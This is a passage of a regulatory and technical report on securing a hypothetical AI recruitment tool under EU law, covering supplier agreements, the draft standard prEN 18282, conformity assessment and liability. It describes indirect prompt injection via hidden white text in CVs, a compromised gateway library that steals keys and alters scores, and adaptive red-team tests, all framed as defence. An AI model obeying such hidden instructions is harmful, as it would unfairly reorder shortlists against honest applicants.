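| Outbound network limits | Block the address the malware used | Block the address the malware used |

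Pinning does well partly because of the assumption about the older version. A company that upgraded at noon UTC on 21 October and recorded the new version's hash would have pinned the malware. A company needs the waiting period to choose a safe version and the pin to stay on that version.

### Replacing a supplier

A provider that has to switch off a component needs a replacement. The software company could replace the gateway with its own code for calling the model company directly, as LiteLLM's maintainers had done for Mistral's models. The ranking tool uses only one model, so it may not need a gateway, and removing the gateway would eliminate the risk of another LiteLLM compromise.

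The model is harder to replace. The model company holds the fine-tuned weights, so to switch, the software company would have to fine-tune another model on the 20,000 applications and repeat the tests for accuracy, fairness and resistance to hidden instructions. It could prepare a second model in advance, but another supplier would then hold the applications and issue another key. It could instead plan for recruiters to read the CVs themselves during an outage, which is practical for 30 applications but not for 10,000.

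## Who is responsible when the weakness is in another company's component?

The provider of a high-risk AI system answers to the authorities for the whole system, whoever made its parts. Article 16 of the AI Act requires the provider to ensure that the system meets the requirements, including the security requirement in Article 15, and a contract with a supplier doesn't remove that duty. If a flaw in the gateway library lets a stranger change applicants' scores, the software company is still responsible, even though volunteers wrote the faulty code, and has to show that it chose, checked and contained the library well enough for the tool's risks.

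Suppliers have duties too, mostly to share information and protect their own products. Anyone the tool harms may also be able to claim compensation directly from a supplier.

### When someone else becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online text of the amended article, describes how another company can take over the provider's role. A distributor, importer, deployer or other party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

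An agency that sells the ranking tool under its own brand therefore becomes the provider, though it may agree with the software company to divide the obligations differently. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the original provider didn't plan for and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. An employer that connects the tool to its mailbox and lets it send rejections would probably be making such a modification, while one that adjusts the settings it was given would not.

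In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) considers it likely that a company using a general-purpose AI system in a high-risk area becomes the system's provider. An employer that never bought a recruitment tool could therefore take on all the provider's duties, including security, if its staff change an ordinary chatbot's purpose by using it to rank CVs.

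The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Since July 2026, Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use. An employer that turns the chatbot into a high-risk system anyway still has the provider's duties, but has no right to the chatbot company's help in meeting them.

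### Written agreements with suppliers

The software company built its system from third-party components, so it depends on Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. The provider and each supplier must specify in writing the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) does not apply to people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

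| Supplier | Agreement needed? | Security matters it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Yes | Model changes, resistance to hidden instructions, protection of the fine-tuned weights |
| Data broker | Probably, if data count as a component | Origin of the applications, who could edit them |
| Maker of the output filter | Yes | Known ways around the filter, updates |
| Cloud company | Yes | Isolation from other customers, warnings of break-ins |
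| Gateway maintainers | No | None guaranteed |
| Volunteers behind the document converter | No | None guaranteed |

The exemption is understandable because volunteers often don't know who uses their code, and they might stop publishing it if they had to sign agreements with strangers. But the gateway handles every CV and access key, and the law doesn't guarantee the software company any information about it. The exemption depends on the licence, not on how important the component is or how much money its maintainers have. If the software company bought a paid edition under a commercial licence, it would need an agreement with the seller.

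Article 53(2) exempts the publisher of a truly open general-purpose model from preparing documentation for other companies, unless the model carries systemic risk. Yet Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement between the software company and that publisher, who may never have heard of the company. The model's licence could hardly serve as the agreement, since open licences usually promise no assistance.

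Article 25 starts to apply to the ranking tool in December 2027. Originally, the Act set no specific EU fine for breaching Article 25(4). MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials to make breaches punishable and to extend the duty to cooperate to model providers. The final Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list in *Article 99*, which sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. A software company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000, and a model company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

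The new fine may not apply to every supplier. The wording that the European Parliament and Council adopted covers the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, deployers, importers and a few similar roles. The model company is a provider of a general-purpose model, but the data broker has none of these roles. If the software company and the broker have no agreement, an authority might therefore be able to fine only the software company for it.

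### What the model company owes its customers

Article 53 gives the software company a separate right to information, which already applies. The model company must prepare documentation for "downstream providers", meaning companies that build AI systems on its model. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including acceptable uses, the model's architecture, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

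Annex XII does not mention the results of security tests. A company whose model carries systemic risk has to document its adversarial testing for the AI Office, but not for its customers. The software company could argue that the model's tendency to obey hidden text is a limitation it needs to understand. That argument seems right, because the company can't properly assess the tool's risks without this information. Its claim to the information would be easier to enforce if Annex XII listed the test results.

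Independent experts drafted the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's transparency chapter mainly aims to get critical information to downstream providers and the AI Office while preserving confidentiality. Signatories promise to answer a downstream provider's request for necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

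Under the chapter (European Commission, 2025), national authorities assessing a high-risk system built on another company's model can ask the AI Office to obtain parts of that model's documentation. An authority could therefore know more about the ranking tool's model than the software company does.

### What the model company has to secure

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act sets no comparable duty for other general-purpose models, so a software company that chooses a smaller model has to rely on its contract.

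The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns this duty into commitments. A signatory defines which attackers it intends to withstand, including outside criminals and insiders. It then protects the weights, for instance by recording where every copy is stored, encrypting the copies, restricting access and having outsiders test the defences. It also checks for tampering. These commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because stealing it would give an attacker little new.

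The commitments chiefly protect the model against theft and tampering. This helps the software company, because an attacker with stolen weights could compute adversarial examples exactly, and one who altered the weights could plant a backdoor. But a model fully protected against both can still follow instructions hidden in a CV as white text.

Signatories also have to make their safety measures resistant to jailbreaks, but this duty concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and a manipulated shortlist isn't one. The software company therefore remains responsible for resistance to prompt injection, what the tool is allowed to do with the model's answers, its own access keys and the origin of the 20,000 applications. It should also find out whether the model company protects customers' fine-tuned copies as strictly as its own weights.

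### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety and security work matches the Code. Such a statement is useful to customers but isn't an independent check.

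A signatory may rely on the Code to show compliance, but the Code doesn't create the legal presumption that a harmonised standard does. The European Parliament and Council confirmed this in the Omnibus. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 and must show another way that they meet them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, as Stan (2026)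 reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Downstream providers have their own channel for complaints about a model company's documentation or cybersecurity. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, describes this channel and a slower start in the member states. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. This delay matters for Article 25(4) because it is one of the rules on high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly enforce.

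### Components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies only to products that connect to a device or network. Under Article 13(5), a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it integrates third-party components, including free and open-source ones, so that they don't compromise the product's security. In the preamble, the legislators suggest checking, for example, whether a component receives regular security updates and whether a public database lists vulnerabilities in it.

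Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. A company that discovered the flaw in the gateway's key check therefore could not repair its own copy without telling the maintainer. The AI Act contains no such duty to help maintainers.

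Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026. A manufacturer that integrates an open-source component is responsible for the security of the finished product, but doesn't become responsible for the component's own compliance with the CRA. The manufacturer can't base the acceptable level of risk on its own tolerance or budget. If the available measures can't adequately address a risk, it may have to change the product's design or purpose.

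Open-source maintainers have lighter duties. The CRA creates the role of open-source steward for organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward has to adopt a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but authorities can't fine it. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free and a paid version has a steward's duties for the free version and a manufacturer's duties for the paid one. An individual who gives software away has no duties under the CRA. The software company should therefore find out who maintains its gateway, because a company or foundation would owe it at least some basic care and a single volunteer would not.

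Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a tool like the one in the example. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, treats cloud-based recruiting software as a product under both the CRA and the AI Act. Orrick reports later Commission guidance that software regularly falls outside the CRA if it runs remotely and users only access it. That guidance isn't binding, but it is the better indication of how authorities will act. Under it, the CRA would not cover the ranking tool if recruiters only open it in a browser.

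The position changes if the software company also supplies a program that recruiters install, such as a plug-in for their email software. The plug-in is a product, and the company's servers become part of it if the plug-in can't perform one of its functions without them. The duty of care over the gateway would then apply, even though the same code was outside the CRA before.

### Compensation for harm

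The AI Act and the CRA give authorities powers over companies, but neither creates a right to claim damages. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers some such claims. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective.

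A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was necessary for safety and within its control. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to publish updates, but it makes the manufacturer liable if the lack of one causes damage. The software company runs the ranking tool on servers it rents, so it could hardly argue that installing a new version of the gateway was beyond its control.

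If a defective component makes a product defective, the manufacturers of both are liable. agentliability-eu, an unofficial guide, points out that an injured person can claim compensation for the damage from any liable party in the chain. That party can then try to recover a share from the others. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person if a defect contributed to the damage.

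The directive does not cover open-source software that is supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from the company but not from the software's volunteer developers. The software company would therefore bear the whole cost of a defect in a volunteer's document converter.

However, the directive would rarely help a job applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so an applicant who misses out on a salary because a rival's hidden text worked has no claim under it. A leak of CVs alone doesn't give rise to a claim either, although data protection law provides a separate right to compensation. The directive matters much more for an AI system in a medical device, where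 a compromised component could injure a patient.

### Can small providers get the information they need?

All these rules work only if the software company can learn enough about its suppliers. Its contract with the model company is probably a standard form accepted online, which a customer with a turnover of €2 million has little power to change. In March 2026, the German AI association KIBV (2026) urged EU legislators not to let contracts push compliance obligations onto smaller providers.

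Parliament proposed such a rule in 2023, which would have made unfair terms about these components unenforceable if a larger company imposed them on a small one. The legislators left it out of the final AI Act, and the Omnibus didn't add it to Article 25. The model company can therefore offer a written agreement that contains little, and the software company has to sign it, find another supplier or risk a fine for having no agreement.

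There is little direct evidence of how often suppliers refuse to help. Schnurr reports that downstream providers are already asking suppliers how they will help with the high-risk rules. One practitioner interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* couldn't verify suppliers' security. The Foundation Model Transparency Index recorded a fall in AI companies' disclosures. These findings fit the complaint, but none compares what small and large customers receive.

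Suppliers also have reasonable objections. Schnurr argues that broad or speculative requests could overwhelm a company with many customers and delay its answers to legitimate requests. Disclosing details of vulnerabilities could also help attackers. Some suppliers don't know that a high-risk system uses their product, for instance when an agent calls a web service that nobody chose in advance.

Schnurr proposes that Article 25(4) apply only to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system. Each supplier would collect what it needs from its own suppliers and pass it on. If the software company had five suppliers and each of those had five of its own, the company would sign five agreements instead of 30. Particularly sensitive information could go to an authority or a trusted third party, which would check it without revealing it to the customer.

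This is more practical than asking a small company to find and negotiate with everyone in the chain, but it has two weaknesses. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) is largely silent about suppliers further up, so the arrangement depends on their contracts with one another. Warnings also take time to pass along the chain. If three companies each take two days to pass one on, the software company receives it on the sixth day, whereas the first recorded attack on LiteLLM's database flaw came 36 hours after the warning reached GitHub's global database.

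Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it. The model company in the example could hardly deny knowing about the use after fine-tuning a model on 20,000 job applications. But if most large model companies excluded recruitment, small providers would have few models left to build on. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series that included the paper. They are not responsible for its content, but large suppliers would benefit from its proposal to limit suppliers' duties.

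Model contract terms could save small companies some negotiation. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary terms, but in June 2026 Schnurr still described them as something the office might develop. Private lawyers have published their own, including SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which contain a clause on providers' third-party suppliers. The EU's community of practice on public procurement of AI updated a set in March 2025, but Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes it as non-binding and intended for public bodies that buy AI systems. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticised an earlier version and warned against relying on such clauses alone. A stronger party can also refuse to accept model terms.

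The software company can make up for some missing information by testing the tool, but tests can't show how well the model company guards its servers or training data. The software company needs documents from the model company or an independent examiner's report to assess that. If the model company refuses, the software company can complain to the AI Office, but it would be complaining about a supplier that holds its fine-tuned weights.

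## How is the cybersecurity of a high-risk AI system assessed before release?

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own security. It works out the risks, records its measures and tests, compares the record with the AI Act's requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. No authority has to approve the record before the system goes on sale, although authorities can ask for it later. The software company will therefore be the first to judge whether its ranking tool is secure enough, and it doesn't yet have a harmonised cybersecurity standard to help it decide.

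### From the risk assessment to the declaration

The procedure starts with the risk management required by Article 9, in which the provider identifies risks, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider records the results in the technical documentation, which must contain the items listed in Annex IV. The provider must complete this documentation before release and keep it for ten years afterwards. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

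The security-related items in Annex IV require the provider to describe the system's architecture, the origin of its training data, and any pre-trained models or third-party tools used in development. The provider must also describe its cybersecurity measures, test methods and metrics, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must list the harmonised standards it applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements, which makes the documentation longer and easier to dispute.

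The provider then carries out the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. Annex VI requires the provider to check that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets the requirements, and that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the adopted AI Act (European Union, 2024) prescribes internal control, without a notified body, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. Employment is one of the seven, so the ranking tool needs no outside assessor.

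The eighth area is biometrics, which includes software that identifies people by their faces at a distance. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements, or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. Neither exists yet for cybersecurity. If that is still true in December 2027, every new system in this area will need an outside assessment.

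For AI in a product such as a medical device, the assessment under the law that governs the product also covers the AI Act's requirements, and a notified body normally carries it out.

A notified body working under Annex VII can demand more evidence and, if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, run its own. It has access to the training and test data and, as a last resort, to the model and its weights. A provider that uses a model hosted by another company doesn't have the weights, so the notified body would depend on that company's cooperation.

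When a company assesses its own system, earning money from the release may bias its judgement of the risk. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues lend this concern some support, because outsiders broke most of the defences that had done well in their inventors' own tests. Those inventors were researchers, who had less money at stake than a provider.

The legislators explained in recital 125 that they limited outside assessment, at least in an initial phase, because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but not of the different risks that AI poses. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. Authorities can also demand the file after release and fine a provider that gives them false information.

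An outside assessment does not guarantee security either, since LiteLLM's audit report contained no warning of the October attack. This evidence suggests that the most useful outside assessor is one who attacks the system. The software company can voluntarily hire such a tester, whose report would be among the most persuasive documents in its file.

### The draft standard, clause by clause

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standardisation organisations, wrote the draft. It covers only AI-specific cybersecurity, so the provider has to look elsewhere for the conventional requirements that still apply to the underlying computers and networks.

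Two of the standard's four guiding principles limit what a provider can expect from it. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Following the standard also does not guarantee protection against every attack, because nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks.

Clause 5 requires a framework that connects threats, vulnerabilities and measures, and clauses 6 to 9 lead from the system's situation to its risks. In clause 6, the provider determines the relevant circumstances and assets. The draft distinguishes circumstances, which are short-term conditions, from the environment, which is made up of long-term factors. A week in which 10,000 people apply would be a circumstance, while an employer's settled practice of reading every CV would be part of the environment. A binding annex to the standard lists the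 AI-specific assets.

Clause 7 deals with vulnerabilities and clause 8 with threats. The language model's tendency to follow instructions in a CV is a vulnerability, and an applicant who hides instructions there is a threat. Clause 9 covers which risks matter and how the provider accepts them. The draft does not set up its own risk management system, so part of the assessment method will come from prEN 18228, another unfinished standard, which CEN-CENELEC put out for comment in the same month (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

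The draft contains two definitions of risk. The first, from the AI Act, combines the probability and severity of harm. The second, for "cybersecurity risk", comes from the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). A note under it refers to harm to an organisation, which does not cover harm to an individual, such as an applicant who loses a place on the shortlist to someone who cheated.

The difference could delay the standard's approval. The European Commission rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management requirement in Article 17, partly because of a fundamentally different understanding of "risk". The Commission gave this reason in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

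Clause 10 sets out measures over about twelve pages. It covers each of the five matters in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws, under the same five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft defines a control as something that limits or contains the consequences of an attack.

A shorter part of clause 10, about a page, covers threats to generative AI, including large language models. Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection, but the draft defines both direct injection, where the attacker addresses the system, and indirect injection, where the instructions arrive inside a document. It also defines confidentiality attacks, which the Act leaves undefined, and includes the theft of hidden instructions among them. The software company could therefore no longer argue that prompt injection is outside the subject. However, the draft gives the company's most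 important threat about half as much space as data poisoning.

Clause 11 covers testing, with separate parts for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, and attacks on the model or algorithm. Another part covers red-team tests, in which people play the attacker and may combine methods. A provider also has to consider what the attacker knows, which made a large difference in the experiments on prompt injection. Clause 12 lists what to document, including the security information in the instructions for use.

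The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The part on acceptance criteria shares one page with four other headings, so it is very unlikely to contain numerical limits for each kind of attack and use. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the scope without mentioning objective criteria. The page may only be a shorter summary, but the omission is also consistent with a decision to promise less.

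### Where the standard stands

CEN-CENELEC held the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, from 15 May to 14 July 2026. The drafters then have to address the comments. In June, CEN-CENELEC gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The latest version DIN lists is still the May 2026 draft.

Normally, the national bodies hold a second, formal vote before publication. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the AI standards by the end of 2026, including publishing a standard directly after a positive enquiry vote. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the union confederation, describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The planned date for prEN 18282 is a few days after the end-of-2026 target.

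A published standard creates a legal presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The only precedent for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July as the first published standard supporting the Act. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). At the same pace of eleven weeks from announcement to citation, the cybersecurity standard would be citable in late March 2027, leaving providers about eight months before the high-risk rules apply.

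That would be enough for a company that only has to reorganise its paperwork, but probably not for one that has to redesign its product. The assumed pace is also optimistic. When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, it found problems with their technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If the Commission finds the final text inadequate, it may reconsider adopting common specifications, which it was not planning to do in early 2026. It also mentioned filling gaps in the meantime with guidance, which would help a careful provider but would not create a presumption of conformity.

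ETSI, the third European standardisation organisation, finished its work sooner. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, went through its enquiry in autumn 2025, and Slovenia adopted it as a national standard in January 2026. It sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. The enquiry version is 16 pages long, compared with more than 50 for prEN 18282.

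ETSI's text and prEN 18282 overlap less than their titles suggest. ETSI's principles include securing the infrastructure and the supply chain, which prEN 18282 does not cover, while prEN 18282 covers individual attacks on models in more detail. The software company could use ETSI's text for its gateway and prEN 18282 for its language model. However, the Commission requested the AI Act's standards from CEN and CENELEC, and following ETSI's text creates no presumption that a system meets Article 15. In the technical documentation, the provider can use ETSI's text only to support its own explanation.

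### Two threats worked through

The table applies the headings of prEN 18282 to hidden instructions in a CV and to a compromised gateway library. Securing the gateway is largely conventional security, so the draft standard would not cover most of the right-hand column. But Article 15(5) covers the gateway, because an attacker who controls it can change the tool's output.

| Step | Hidden instructions in a CV | Compromised gateway library |
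|---|---|---|
| Circumstances and assets | Strangers write the CVs, and a recruiter reads all 30. The asset is a fair ranking | The library handles every CV, score and access key |
| Vulnerability | The model can obey text in a CV | The library's code runs with access to the keys |
| Threat | An applicant adds white text | An attacker publishes a malicious version |
| Prevent | The converter discards invisible text | Pinned version with hash, three-day wait before updates |
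| Detect | Flag a CV whose score drops when the model sees only job titles and dates | Alerts for blocked connections, comparison with scores obtained without the gateway |
| Respond | A recruiter judges the flagged CV without the score | Disconnect the machine and cancel the keys |
| Resolve | Correct the converter and repeat affected rankings | Rebuild the machine with a clean version |
| Control | Score each CV separately | Limit the key to one model and the machine to permitted addresses |
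| Test | Adaptive attacks on test CVs | A harmless imitation of a malicious version |

Many of the gateway measures have pass-or-fail tests. For example, the software company can build a fake malicious version that tries to send a dummy key to an unlisted address, then check whether the installer rejects the file and whether the network blocks the transfer. Another tester repeating the trial on the same setup should get the same result.

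A gateway that changes scores is harder to detect. The company could score a sample of CVs through a direct connection to the model company and compare the results with the gateway's scores. If the gateway changed one score in a hundred by more than the model's normal variation, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one changed score. If the attacker changed only a friend's score, the sample would almost certainly miss it.

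The company also needs to estimate the probability of a compromise, but there is very little data for this. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. If such events occur at random with a constant average rate, two in about a year are consistent with a rate anywhere from one every four years to seven a year (95% confidence interval). The rate probably isn't constant, because the maintainers changed their release process after each compromise. Any single probability in the risk assessment is therefore mostly a judgement.

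The company has a reason not to spend long on that figure, because Article 9 puts eliminating a risk by design first. If the company keeps the gateway instead of calling the model directly, it should explain why in the file.

For hidden instructions, the company can measure more, but the result depends heavily on what it counts. In its earlier test, the success rate of known attacks stayed within its limit of 1% of attempts. Suppose it now hires an outside team, which makes up to 50 attempts to get each of 200 weak CVs onto the shortlist, learning from each failure. The team succeeds with six CVs, after an average of 25 attempts each.

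That is 6 successes in 9,850 attempts, or 0.06%, well below the threshold. But the team succeeded with 6 of 200 CVs, or 3%, so the tool would have failed the same test if the company had written "at most 1% of applicants" instead of "at most 1% of attempts".

The choice also changes the estimate of harm. Suppose employers use the tool for 10,000 vacancies a year with 30 applicants each, and 1% of applicants hide instructions, roughly the share found in the résumé study that *ResumeShield* summarises. At a success rate of 0.06%, those 3,000 attackers would manipulate about 2 shortlists a year, and at 3% about 90. An ordinary applicant's success rate is closer to 0.06%, and that of an applicant who has practised on a similar tool is closer to 3%. The 3% is based on only six successes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%.

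Testing cannot determine whether 90 manipulated shortlists a year are acceptable. That depends on whether a recruiter reads every CV or the tool rejects most applicants unread. The honest applicants who lose their places will also judge the number differently.

The software company would file the following evidence on these two threats:

- a diagram of the tool that shows where outside text enters and which component holds which key
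- the reasons for keeping the gateway, with a list of software components and their hashes
- the method and dated, signed results of both attack tests, including the attackers' knowledge and number of attempts
- the results of the trial with the fake malicious version
- the accuracy and fairness results with the protective measures switched on
- the decision to accept the remaining risk, with the name of the person who made it
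- the security information for employers, such as the warning that a high score may come from manipulation

An authority could check most of these items against the tool, but it could assess only the reasoning behind the estimated probability of a compromise, the choice of attacker and the acceptance of the remaining risk.

### Should the standard set numbers?

Without agreed thresholds, two providers could run similar tests, choose different units and both declare their systems secure. A provider also can't know in advance whether an authority will accept its figure.

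A single number for all systems would be worse, though, because the same attack success rate can cause little harm in one use and great harm in another. A fixed set of test attacks wouldn't work either, since Nasr and colleagues showed that a good score on such a set can be weak evidence of security.

Under the Commission's review criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. These criteria are harder to apply to prompt-injection tests than to tests of lifts or toys, because the result of a prompt-injection test depends on the tester's skill and resources, as Kurakin and colleagues found.

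A standard could partly satisfy both sides by specifying how providers test and report while letting them set the threshold. It could prescribe a minimum number of attempts, require testing against an attacker who adapts, and define success per applicant as well as per attempt. Figures like the 3% in the example would then at least be comparable between providers.

### Certification and the Cyber Resilience Act

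A provider can also use a certificate or statement of conformity under the EU Cybersecurity Act. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system with either document is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if the Official Journal lists the scheme, but only as far as the document covers that requirement. The first EU scheme, EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, an established method for evaluating the security of IT products. A certificate that covers only conventional protections would not show whether a language model follows instructions contained in a CV.

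The European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), part of the CRA, provides a third route. A product that falls under both the CRA and the AI Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the CRA declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This route does not cover accuracy and robustness, which must be proven separately.

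Under the third condition, the manufacturer must demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires, which it can't do without examining the attacks that the article covers. But it can do this work once for both laws. According to Jugel's summary for the AI Office, such products undergo one conformity assessment, which by default follows the AI Act's procedure.

That default alone would weaken the checks on some sensitive products. The CRA requires an outside assessment for many "important" products, such as firewalls, and "critical" ones, such as smart cards, while the AI Act might allow the same manufacturer to assess its own product. Article 12 makes an exception. If such a product would otherwise go through the AI Act's internal control, the manufacturer must follow the CRA's procedure for the CRA's cybersecurity requirements and internal control for everything else. The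 exception does not cover less sensitive important products whose manufacturers may also assess their own products under the CRA, for instance because they fully applied harmonised standards.

A product's core functionality determines whether it is important or critical, according to Orrick's report on the Commission's July 2026 guidance. Password managers are on the list of important products, but if the software company sold an email plug-in that also stored the recruiter's password, the plug-in would not count as a password manager.

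The larger obstacle for the ranking tool is that Article 12 applies only to products within the CRA's scope. A tool that recruiters only open in a browser is probably out of scope, in which case the software company couldn't use this route. The company could use the route for a version with an installed plug-in.

Even then, the product excludes some systems that matter for supply-chain attacks. According to Orrick, the guidance does not treat internal systems such as build pipelines and update distribution systems as part of the product's remote processing. Attackers reached LiteLLM's users in 2026 through systems of this kind. An assessment limited to the product could therefore miss the system that builds it.

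The first standard for the CRA appeared on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic cybersecurity principles for products, from design to decommissioning, with more than 30 further standards in preparation. The standard would help the software company organise its work on the plug-in and the gateway. But its principles are broad enough to apply to both door locks and operating systems, so they are unlikely to specify how well a language model must resist a hidden instruction. The company would still need something like prEN 18282 for the third condition.

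The Commission may publish guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together, but the July document leaves most of that subject open. The timing is also slightly awkward, because most of the CRA starts to apply nine days after the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems.

### Who writes the rules for the assessment

If providers mostly assess themselves against a standard, the people who write the standard have a good deal of power. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how CEN and CENELEC develop the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

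The Commission replied that it had no information on the experts' affiliations. On the committee's internal platform, it could see only which national standards body had appointed each person. The committee's code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who said what, and CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the organisations involved. The Commission pointed to a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

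That figure answers the complaint only in part. "Independents" may include consultants whose clients have an interest in the outcome, which is what the complainant wanted disclosed. The count also doesn't show which experts have time to draft text and attend every meeting. The Commission has a fair point that standards need people who know how companies build AI systems, and it spends public money to help consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part.

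The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November on the inquiry (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she stressed that transparency matters for measures that play a key role in carrying out EU law, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it.

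Her decision doesn't settle whether industry has weakened the cybersecurity draft. If the final acceptance criteria are vague, outsiders will struggle to learn whether the experts left out numbers because they thought them scientifically premature or because some of their employers found them inconvenient.

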